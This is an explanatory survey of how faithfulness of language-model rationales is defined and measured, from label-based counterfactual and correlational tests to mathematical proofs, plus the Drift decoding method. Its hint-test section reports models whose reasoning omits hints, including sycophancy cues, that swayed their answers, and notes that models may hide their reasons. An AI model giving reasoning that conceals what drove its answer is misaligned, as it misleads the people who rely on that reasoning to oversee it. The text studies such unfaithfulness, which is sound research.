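# Faithful Rationales Beyond Classification: Measuring and Generating Them for Mathematical Proofs

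## What faithfulness means for a label and for a proof

A rationale is text that a language model gives as the reasons for its output, either before or after the output itself. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that leads up to a final answer. A developer may read such text to find out where a model went wrong, and a mathematician may read it to learn whether the model has found a method that will work on the next problem too. Both assume that the text reflects how the model arrived at its output, and faithfulness is the degree to which it does.

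Researchers developed the idea of faithfulness, and most of the tests for it, on tasks where the model picks one label from a short list. A mathematical proof is a different kind of output, and the word "faithful" has several easily confused meanings in writing about proofs.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in its input as the grounds for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better at their own task because sensible-looking highlights go with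 right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system chose its answer.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 6, drops the carry and gives 62, with the rationale "6 times 7 is 42, write 2; 6 times 1 is 6, write 6". The arithmetic is wrong, but the rationale may still be faithful, since it shows where the model dropped the carry. If another model retrieves 102 from memory and then writes out a long multiplication it never performed, its rationale is unfaithful even though every line is true.

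Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for testing from this. The first is that people cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by judging its quality, because a judge who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The second is that they cannot measure it by comparison with the answers people consider right, because wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones do. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information. They therefore ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a yes or no.

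Some later work builds correctness back into the definition. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) counts a model's thinking process as faithful only if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the final answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports a "proof-faithfulness audit" of a model whose training rewarded only correct final answers. The model attempted 500 fresh problems four times each, and the audit checked the reasoning in the attempts that ended in the right answer. In 89.4% of those attempts, earlier assertions entailed the final answer. This finding concerns logical validity and leaves open whether the model used those assertions to reach the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, list faithfulness and validity as two targets for evaluation. Keeping them separate is useful because, if faithfulness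 required correctness, the rationale for 62 would count as unfaithful, even though such a rationale helps a developer find a fault.

### When the output is a label, and when it is a proof

Natural language inference is a typical labelled task, one whose answer comes from a short fixed list. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one example from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023), the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and gave the rationale that not all men are tall.

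In classification, the label gives only the decision, and a separate rationale is supposed to explain it. Some systems write the rationale without access to the label, while others take the label as an input. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) used the second kind in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, and found in preliminary experiments that flipping the label could change the form of the explanation. In both cases, a tester knows which decision the rationale is supposed to explain. A counterfactual test can change one word of the input, check whether the label changes, and look for that word in the new rationale.

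A proof has no such division. For example, the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd integer n can be proved in four steps.

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. So 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8, which means that 8 divides n² − 1.

A dependency graph shows which earlier steps each step of a proof depends on. In the graph for this proof, an arrow runs from the hypothesis that n is odd to step 1, and another from step 1 to step 2. Step 4 receives arrows from steps 2 and 3. No arrow connects step 2 to step 3, because k(k + 1) is even for any integer k. (A stricter graph would add an arrow from step 1 to step 3, because step 1 introduces k.) The proof therefore has two branches that meet only at step 4. An error in step 2 would not affect step 3, but it would invalidate one of the two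 steps that step 4 depends on.

All four lines give reasons why the theorem is true, and they would prove it just as well if the model had copied them from a textbook or found them by luck. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a protocol that uses this fact. In the rare event that a model's hallucinations lead to a valid formal proof, the protocol returns that proof as valid. The paper compares this to how mathematicians' ideas for proofs often come in flashes and even in dreams.

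So the proof is an output, and it is also a rationale when someone reads it as an account of how the model reached the theorem. It can be unfaithful only when read that way. The theorem can also be proved by noting that an odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8, and that the squares of all four leave a remainder of 1. Another proof factors n² − 1 into (n − 1)(n + 1), two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4. A model might reach the theorem through the remainders, or because it saw the statement many times in training, and then write the four lines about k. The proof would be correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't reach the theorem that way.

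This makes no difference to the theorem, but it matters to a reader who wants to predict how the same model will handle a variant, such as one where n may be even, or who has to decide how far to rely on a long proof that nobody has checked in full.

### How a model writes a proof

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. If x is the prompt and the proof y consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole proof is a product with one factor per token:

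p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each run passes through a network of fixed depth. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a single run therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, and that writing down intermediate steps is a practical way around this limit. Once "n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)" is in the text, every later run can take it as input. A reasoning trace can therefore contribute to the proof, but it doesn't have to, because every later run also has the theorem as input and may use that directly.

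*Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, draws a further contrast between chain of thought and formal mathematics. A proof assistant, which is software that mechanically checks proofs in a formal language, keeps an explicit record of what remains to be proved and validates each step against it. A language model writing a chain of thought has no such record and continues the text as a plausible argument typically would.

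Because the text is generated piece by piece, a program can also steer it without retraining the model. In reward-guided decoding, the program gets several continuations from the model, has a second model score them, and keeps the high-scoring ones or makes them more likely. After step 1 of the odd-number proof, the candidates for the next line might be the correct n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), an error such as n² − 1 = 4k² + 2k, and a detour that tries n = 3. A scorer for algebraic correctness would give the error a low score, and a scorer for brevity would give the detour a low score. The method selects for whatever the scorer measures, and a scorer that receives only the text has no access to the computation that produced it.

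### Four things a proof can be faithful to

Authors use "faithful" for four different relations. A proof can be faithful to the computation that produced it, to the model's reasoning trace, or to the statement the model had to prove. A formal proof can also be faithful to the informal argument it translates.

Faithfulness to the computation is the sense that carries over from labels to proofs. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a study of small synthetic tasks, gives a weaker and a stronger definition of it. Under the weaker one, a trace is faithful if its intermediate step and solution are the ones the prompt determines. The stronger definition uses an intervention, in which the experimenter supplies an intermediate step that does not fit the prompt and observes how the model responds. Suppose the task is to compute n² − 1 for n = 7, and a model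 writes "n² = 49" and answers 48. This trace satisfies the weaker definition whether the model used the step or worked straight from the prompt. If the experimenter changes the step to "n² = 50", a model that uses the step will answer 49, while one that works straight from the prompt will still answer 48.

A proof can also be faithful to the reasoning trace that came before it. Many models write a long trace and then a separate, cleaner answer. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term "draft-to-answer faithfulness" for cases where the answer stage depends on the draft alone and reaches the same conclusion. Comparing conclusions reveals little about proofs, because a trace that works through the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a written proof that works with k both end in the same theorem but argue for it differently. This difference need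 not be a fault, since mathematicians routinely publish a tidier argument than the one they found first. Also, a written proof that copies its trace line by line can still be unfaithful to the model's computation if the trace played no part in that computation.

Whether a proof is faithful to the statement depends on which theorem it proves. Erdős Problem 728, a question about the divisibility of factorials, shows that a sound argument may still prove a version of the problem that was not intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic. The statement on the problem's website was vague, and it was unclear whether Erdős had meant the version that the proof settled. A day later Barreto asked another model, GPT-5.2 Pro, whether the argument could be upgraded to the version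 that forum participants had by then identified as the intended one, and the write-up now treats the problem as fully resolved. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as an affirmative answer to a strengthened formulation, and notes that the original statement is ambiguous.

A proof assistant does not remove this difficulty. Its acceptance shows that a proof fits the encoded statement, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this does not by itself establish that the encoding captures the informal statement. The translation must also preserve errors. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that c > a follows from a > b and b > c, which a faithful translator must turn into a false formal statement. It also reports a real case in which a translation model received an invalid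 step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5 and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the premises could never hold and the bad conclusion followed trivially.

The remaining sense concerns the argument and not the statement. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, start from a proposition of Euclid's, that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece equal to the shorter side, and ends up with a smaller triangle equal to a larger one. The paper sets out three proofs of the proposition in Lean, a widely used proof assistant:

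- One matches the triangle with its own mirror image and never makes Euclid's construction.
- Another, from earlier work, recovers the outline of his argument but leaves many of his sentences to an automated procedure.
- The last follows him sentence by sentence.

Lean accepts all three because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Only the last is faithful in Mao and colleagues' sense, and they treat even its faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a formal proof must fill gaps that the original leaves open.

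*ProofFlow* (2025) describes the same problem at the level of single steps. An automated prover may take a "shortcut" and derive a late step from the theorem's conditions alone, skipping the original argument's intermediate steps. This is a failure if the aim is to formalise that particular argument rather than to find any proof. In the odd-number example, Lean would accept a formal proof that checked the four remainders by brute force, even though it would not include any of the argument about k.

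These meanings are easy to confuse because a close match between two texts can look like evidence of how the model reasoned. If a Lean proof mirrors a model's written proof line by line, the argument is sound as written, but the model may have reasoned differently, as the two models with n = 7 show. Comparing texts is also easier, since a reader or a program can start checking a proof against its trace, its statement or an informal original without knowing anything about the model. Testing faithfulness to the computation, the main subject of what follows, requires changing something and rerunning the model, which is simplest when the output is a label.

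## Controlled tests on tasks with a fixed list of answers

Counterfactual tests on labelled tasks can be run without access to the model's internals. Most later tests of written rationales use ideas from the version Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023.

### The counterfactual test

The example about the man in the symphony shows the whole procedure. The model had labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" as neutral. Atanasova and colleagues inserted one word, making it "A tall person in a blue suit", and the label changed to contradiction. The new rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which has nothing to do with colour. The steps are:

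1. Run the model on the original input and record the label.
2. Insert a word, or a few consecutive words, and run the model again.
3. If the label stays the same, try another insertion.
4. If the label changes, search the new rationale for the inserted words. If none of them appears, count the rationale as unfaithful.

Most inserted words don't change the label, so the test needs a way to find those that do. Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model, the editor, to fill in one to three consecutive hidden tokens of an input, given the label. At test time they gave the editor a different label from the one the tested model had chosen, so that its insertions would tend to push that model towards the different label. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Both methods tried four positions in each input, with four candidates at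 each.

The tests used versions of T5-base, a small language model, in four arrangements that differed in whether one model or two produced the label and the rationale, and in whether the rationale depended on the label. The three datasets were e-SNLI, which consists of natural language inference problems; CoS-E, which has commonsense questions with three options; and ComVE, which has pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense. The table shows the arrangement that produced the most unfaithful rationales on each dataset, with the insertions from both methods combined.

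| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Share of those whose rationale left the insertion out | Unfaithful rationales as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |

The last column depends on how many insertions the tester tries, since more would find more failures, and a rationale that passes may still be unfaithful in some other way. The column therefore does not estimate how often these models' rationales are unfaithful in general. An inserted word can also act indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues presumed this was rare and left it for later work. They did read 100 cases for each model to check whether the rationales paraphrased the insertions, and found none that did.

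### Using the probabilities

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with the counterfactual test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. A model can always pass by copying its whole input into the rationale. The test also counts an inserted word as important only if it changes the top label, so a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one from 1% to 49% does not. Their correlational version measures how much each insertion shifts the probabilities, and whether rationales mention words that cause large shifts more often than words that cause small ones.

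The measure of the shift is the total variation distance. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the labels before and after the insertion, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(label) − Q(label)|

In one example, the premise is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a shift of 0.7, and the largest Llama-2 model's explanation was that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". To see how the score works, suppose three models share the invented probabilities below and differ only in which words appear in their rationales.

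| Inserted word | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Shift | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | | | | |
| joyous | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| tired | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 | yes | no | yes |
| brown | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
| four-legged | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.00 | no | no | yes |

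Only "joyous" changes the top label, and all three models mention it, so all three pass the original test. The correlational score is the Pearson correlation between the shift and the mention, with 1 for a mention and 0 for none. The average shift is 0.30, so the four shifts differ from the average by 0.40, 0.10, −0.20 and −0.30. For model A, the mentions differ from their average by ½, ½, −½ and −½. Multiplying each shift difference by its mention difference and adding the products gives 0.50, and dividing by √(0.30 × 1) ≈ 0.55 gives a correlation of 0.91. The same calculation gives 0.37 for model B. Model C repeats its input every time, so readers can't tell from its rationales which words mattered, and the correlation is undefined because its mentions never vary.

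The two scores can rank datasets in opposite orders. Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2 on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options. When the largest model gave its answer before its rationale, 24.1% of its ECQA rationales failed the original test, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI, so ECQA looked better. The correlations reversed that order, at 0.083 for ECQA and 0.411 for e-SNLI. This is probably because the ECQA rationales were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned nearly every inserted word whether or not it mattered.

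In a follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found that the probabilities matter less than the first paper's title suggests. They tested 75 models and replaced the size of the shift with a yes or no for whether the top label changed. This simpler correlation accounted for 92% of the variance in the original one. The correlational version mainly adds a comparison with words that had no effect.

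That comparison also has a weakness, because random insertions rarely change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of those that don't. If the two kinds of word are equally common, the yes-or-no correlation is 0.60. If only one word changes the answer for every hundred that don't, the correlation falls to about 0.15, although the model's rationales are just as informative. The follow-up therefore proposes a score that compares the two rates of mention directly, using rationales requested at several lengths. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. Siegel and colleagues caution that these are commonsense tasks, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find convincing. They add that the trend might not hold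 where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

### Hints, and counterfactuals that the model writes

In a hint test, the tester gives a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the answer changes, the tester checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. They biased prompts by, for instance, attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the models' reasoning never mentioned features that had swayed their answers. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

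The rate also depends on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Even when the output is a single letter, deciding whether a text "acknowledges" a hint takes judgement. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that for hints appealing to sycophancy, two of them agreed barely more often than chance.

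*Lie to Me* counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find a sound argument for it. The argument would then be part of how the model reached C, though an incomplete account of it.

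Another approach has the model write the counterfactual. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked models to edit as few words of a text as possible so that their own classification would change, and then had the models classify the edited text. For example, after labelling a film review negative, Llama 3 8B changed "Alas, these are only hints" to "And indeed, these are more than just hints". Some edits fail to change the classification, so Randl and colleagues conclude that each one needs checking, which is easy to do.

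*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference, using the same three stages (classify, edit, classify again). It measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that change the model's own answer. The flip rate correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Asking the model to name its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked, but it lowered the flip rate.

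A high flip rate is limited evidence that a model knows its own workings, because the model can produce successful edits from its knowledge of the task alone. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" will change the answer of almost any competent classifier of film reviews. Kalyvas and colleagues say that the edits do not give direct access to a model's reasoning. They also test only binary classification, which they list as a limitation for multiple-choice and open-ended tasks. In their basic setup, the prompt asks for an edit that would receive the opposite label, so the task must have exactly two labels.

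### Do the tests detect unfaithful rationales?

These scores are easy to compute when the list of labels is short, but they may not measure faithfulness. Testing whether they do requires rationales already known to be faithful or unfaithful, and a model's true reasons are normally unknown. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this by editing models to reach the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but the rationale "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first copy. For that copy, a good metric should score this rationale higher than the one about a lawyer. The share of such pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its diagnosticity, and random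 guessing would give 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four tasks: fact-checking, completing analogies, counting objects, and answering multi-step questions. No metric was reliably better than guessing across all models and tasks. The most consistent one rewords the model's reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored between 0.51 and 0.61 in the eight combinations of model and task, and was statistically significantly better than guessing in five. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots to see how much the answer depends on it, scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma. On the multi-step questions, the closest of the four tasks to a proof, no metric did significantly better than guessing.

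The counterfactual test scored 0.000 in all eight combinations, more likely because of ties than because it always preferred the wrong rationale. The test gives only a pass or a fail, both rationales in a pair usually get the same verdict, and the diagnosticity formula counts a tie as a failure. The metrics based on altered reasoning also fell close to zero when Zaman and Srivastava reduced them to pass or fail. The result therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish the two rationales in such a pair. This is a serious limitation, but the test could still detect other kinds of unfaithfulness. The comparison did not include the correlational version of the test.

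The edited models are also an imperfect standard. If an edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful rationale than to the unfaithful one. This was almost always true for fact-checking but true less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the analogy edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The highest score in the comparison, 0.939, comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

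Disagreement between metrics is a further reason for doubt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's own rationales to include as examples in its prompts. They found that the metrics can disagree substantially, and that the choice of metric affected both which rationales were selected and how much they helped. Labels make tests easier to run and score, but it is still hard to show that the scores measure faithfulness.

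### What the fixed list supplies

The counterfactual tests use the list of labels in several ways, and a proof has no direct equivalent for any of them. The theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n can serve as an example for the comparison.

When the answers come from a fixed list, a program can detect a changed output by comparing labels such as "neutral" and "contradiction". Proofs are harder to compare because two proofs of the same theorem will nearly always differ as texts. If one writes n = 2k + 1 and the other n = 2m − 1, most mathematicians would call them the same argument, while a proof by remainders is a different one, and there are many cases in between. Setting the model to always choose its most probable token, as Siegel and colleagues did in 2025, removes random variation between runs, but one inserted word can still change an early token, and every later token depends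 on that one. A tester can instead check whether the proof is valid or reaches the same conclusion, but both checks miss a complete change of method.

The total variation distance requires the probability of every possible answer before and after the change. Natural language inference has only three possible answers, so this takes three probabilities each time. The probability of one particular proof is also easy to compute, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but the distance requires the probabilities of all possible proofs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of 200 tokens, and a tester would also have to group the ones that express the same argument. The 2025 follow-up suggests that losing the probabilities is tolerable if a tester can still see whether the answer changed, but this is unclear for a proof.

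The editor in the original counterfactual test works because the tester can give it a known alternative label as a target. Sia and colleagues go further and derive the label the model should give to an altered input if its rationale is faithful. Suppose the model judges that a premise entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and its rationale is that the dog is an animal. Then it should also judge that the premise entails "The animal is barking at the girl". Proofs have no fixed list of alternatives. A tester may know that the odd-number theorem has a proof by remainders and try to push the model towards it, but the model may have other methods that the tester hasn't thought of. The tester can set a different kind of target by making the theorem false, since the model should then stop claiming to prove it.

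**A chance baseline.** Random guessing is right a third of the time on e-SNLI, a fifth on ECQA and half on ComVE, so a tester can check whether the model can do the task at all. The scores for rationales need a baseline too. In the correlational test it is 0, the average correlation when mentions of the inserted words are unrelated to the words' effect. The original test has no obvious baseline, since an empty rationale always fails and a copy of the input always passes. For proofs, a tester has to measure the baseline. If seven out of ten proofs use remainders when the prompt includes a hint about them, and six out of ten do so without the hint, the hint had little effect.

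A label occupies one place in the output, so the tester can read the probabilities there and tell whether the rationale came before or after it. Siegel and colleagues use this order to separate two properties. A rationale written after the answer may describe the model's decision accurately, but only one written before the answer can have contributed to it. A proof has no single position at which to measure the decision. In a proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 when n is odd, the line n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) comes after the decision to write n as 2k + 1 and before the conclusion, so it may be both a consequence of one choice and a cause of the next.

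Searching a rationale for an inserted word is informative when the rationale is short enough to leave most words out. The rationales in e-SNLI are short and formulaic, and a published list of templates such as "X is the same as Y" covers 97.4% of those in the training set. In another test, Atanasova and colleagues used these templates to turn rationales into new inputs and checked whether the model gave the same label. They could do this for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI test inputs, depending on the model, and found no way to do it for CoS-E. The word search fails on the long rationales in ECQA, and proofs are a more extreme case. Almost any proof of the odd-number theorem will begin with the statement that n is odd, so finding the word "odd" in it provides very little information.

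### Removing the list

Tests of counterfactual simulatability have already moved from labels to free text. They measure how well a model's explanation lets people predict its output on other inputs. If a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it then says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced two measures of simulatability. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and generality is the variety of inputs for which the explanation allows a prediction. The study found no correlation between simulatability and how plausible people found the explanations.

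That work used tasks with a fixed answer. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended it to news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact wording of these outputs, so the researchers used predictions about parts of them instead. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an output and an explanation, split the explanation into small units such as "mentions the key event", and wrote three new inputs to which the explanation should apply. Human annotators then checked whether each unit was present in the new input and whether it appeared in the model's output for that input.

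| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The method worked for summaries but much less well for medical advice, partly because of the procedure. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. For summaries, 74 of the 76 new inputs suited the explanation, compared with 52 of 90 for medical advice. The model's behaviour was also harder to predict on medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues explain that someone who reports chest pain during exercise may get quite different advice after adding that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement. When the researchers put the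 original explanation into the prompt for the new input, precision rose to 1.00, so the scoring can detect when a model follows its explanation.

The good result for summaries should be interpreted with some caution because almost any competent summary mentions the key event. An explanation that includes this prediction will predict the output well even if it contains no information about the particular model that wrote it. A fair comparison would make the same predictions using explanations from a different model.

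For a proof, the units could be steps or methods, such as "write n as 2k + 1" and "use the fact that one of k and k + 1 is even". A tester could look for them in the model's proof of a related theorem. Proofs are probably more like medical advice than news summaries, because a small change in the problem can require a different argument. If the new theorem is that 3 divides n² − 1 whenever 3 does not divide n, the two statements look alike, but n may now be even, and the fact about k and k + 1 doesn't help. A model that drops both steps has not contradicted its earlier explanation, and a tester needs to know enough mathematics to see that before counting the change against the model.

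## Experiments in generating more faithful rationales for labels

Several groups have used tests of faithfulness as targets, trying to make models write rationales that do better on them. Some steer the model while it writes, and others retrain it. Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a label or another short answer, and each method relies on that answer differently.

### How Drift chooses a label and a rationale

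In *Drift*, Li, Yan and He (2025) steer a model without retraining it. They focus on rationales that are unfaithful because they leave out key information from the input. In their opening example, a student explains endocytosis and exocytosis, two ways in which a cell moves substances across its membrane. A general Llama-3 model gave this answer 0 points, but 1 point after the researchers removed one of the answer's two key elements. A copy of the model trained on biology exams gave the full answer 2 points and named both processes. After the removal, it gave 1 point and cited exocytosis.

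Drift lets an expert model of this kind choose among rationales that the general model, called the backbone, writes. A separate classifier predicts the label. The procedure is:

1. The classifier reads the input and predicts a label.
2. For the first token of the output, the program deletes every label word except the classifier's from the backbone's vocabulary. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
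3. The backbone goes on to write the rationale, and the program keeps up to ten candidate texts at once.
4. After each new token, the expert model scores every candidate for how well it fits what the expert would write.
5. When the candidates are finished, the program averages each one's scores over its tokens and returns the candidate with the highest average.

Li and colleagues present this as a form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that keep several weighted partial outputs during generation.

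Step 2 can rule out the other labels at a given position, but it cannot guarantee that the classifier's own label appears. Suppose the backbone gives "entailment" a probability of 0.50 as the first token, "neutral" 0.20 and "contradiction" 0.10, with the other 0.20 spread over words that are not labels. If the classifier predicts contradiction, the program deletes "entailment" and "neutral" and rescales the rest. "Contradiction" then has a probability of one third, and the words that are not labels share the other two thirds.

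Li and colleagues call the expert's score a lookahead reward because it is meant to favour tokens that lead to good text later. In the algorithm as printed, the expert scores only text that already exists. Later tokens matter because the algorithm picks a candidate only at the end, so one that starts weakly can still be chosen.

### Results with Drift

The experiments used 100 test items from each of seven datasets. Four of the datasets come from ASAP, a collection of student answers to science and biology exam questions, where the label is a mark from 0 to 3. SNLI and MNLI are natural language inference datasets, and TruthfulQA, used here in multiple-choice form, has questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the results with Llama-3-8B as the backbone. "Expert" means that the expert model wrote both the label and the rationale.

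| Dataset | Accuracy: backbone | Expert | Drift | Faithfulness: backbone | Expert | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question 1 | 28% | 76% | 57% | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| Exam question 2 | 28% | 48% | 68% | 0.051 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| Exam question 3 | 45% | 71% | 90% | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Exam question 4 | 38% | 67% | 84% | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.102 |
| SNLI | 49% | 76% | 69% | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
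| MNLI | 57% | 76% | 77% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 70% | 73% | 0.020 | 0.240 | 0.180 |
| Average | 42% | 69% | 74% | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Drift raised average accuracy from 42% to 74% and more than doubled the average faithfulness score. But the expert alone matched Drift's average faithfulness, so combining it with the backbone brought no average gain over the expert. Drift's faithfulness score was higher than the expert's on three datasets and lower on four. With Mistral-7B as the backbone, Drift outperformed the backbone in both accuracy and faithfulness on all seven datasets.

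The classifier alone was right 87% of the time, 13 points better than Drift. Outputs that don't follow the required format count as wrong, and the loophole in step 2 may account for part of the gap. When Li and colleagues used the classifier's restriction without the expert, accuracy rose on the exam questions but fell on natural language inference and TruthfulQA, which they attribute to multi-token labels. Using the expert's scores without the classifier improved faithfulness on all three tasks, and the full method had the highest accuracy and faithfulness on each.

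They also replaced the exam expert with a weaker one, a Mistral-based model trained to answer science questions but never to mark students' work. Average accuracy on the exam questions was 59%, compared with 75% for the specialised expert and 35% for the backbone. Li and colleagues conclude that the expert need not be trained on the task, and the accuracy figures support this. The faithfulness scores are harder to explain, because the weaker expert scored higher on all four questions, averaging 0.096 compared with 0.066 for the specialised one. If learning to mark exams made the rationales faithful, the specialised expert should have scored higher.

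Another comparison replaced the expert's scoring with logit fusion, which mixes the expert's and the backbone's probabilities for each token as the text is written. Average accuracy on the exam questions fell to 31% and faithfulness to 0.026. But logit fusion failed to produce a response for more than half of the items, so these figures are weak evidence of how faithful its rationales are when it works. Drift adds only modest running time. On exam question 4 it took 116 minutes, 32% longer than the 88 minutes the backbone took with ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate texts during generation.

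### What Drift's faithfulness scores measure

The faithfulness column combines two different scores. For the exam questions, the researchers deleted an important clause from the student's answer and had the model write a new rationale. The score is the clause's similarity in meaning to the old rationale minus its similarity to the new one. For the other three datasets, they added or substituted a word in the input, and the score is the share of new rationales that contain the new word. The overall average of 0.112 is a mean of four similarity differences and three percentages, so it has no clear interpretation.

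The word score resembles the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues but doesn't require the label to change, which is that test's central condition. In one of Drift's examples, the premise "Requires free registration" becomes "frugally Requires free registration", and the hypothesis is "Does not require free registration." The two sentences contradict each other with or without "frugally". Drift's rationale repeated the word, and Li and colleagues count this in its favour, but under a correlational test it would count against the model because the word probably had no effect on the answer.

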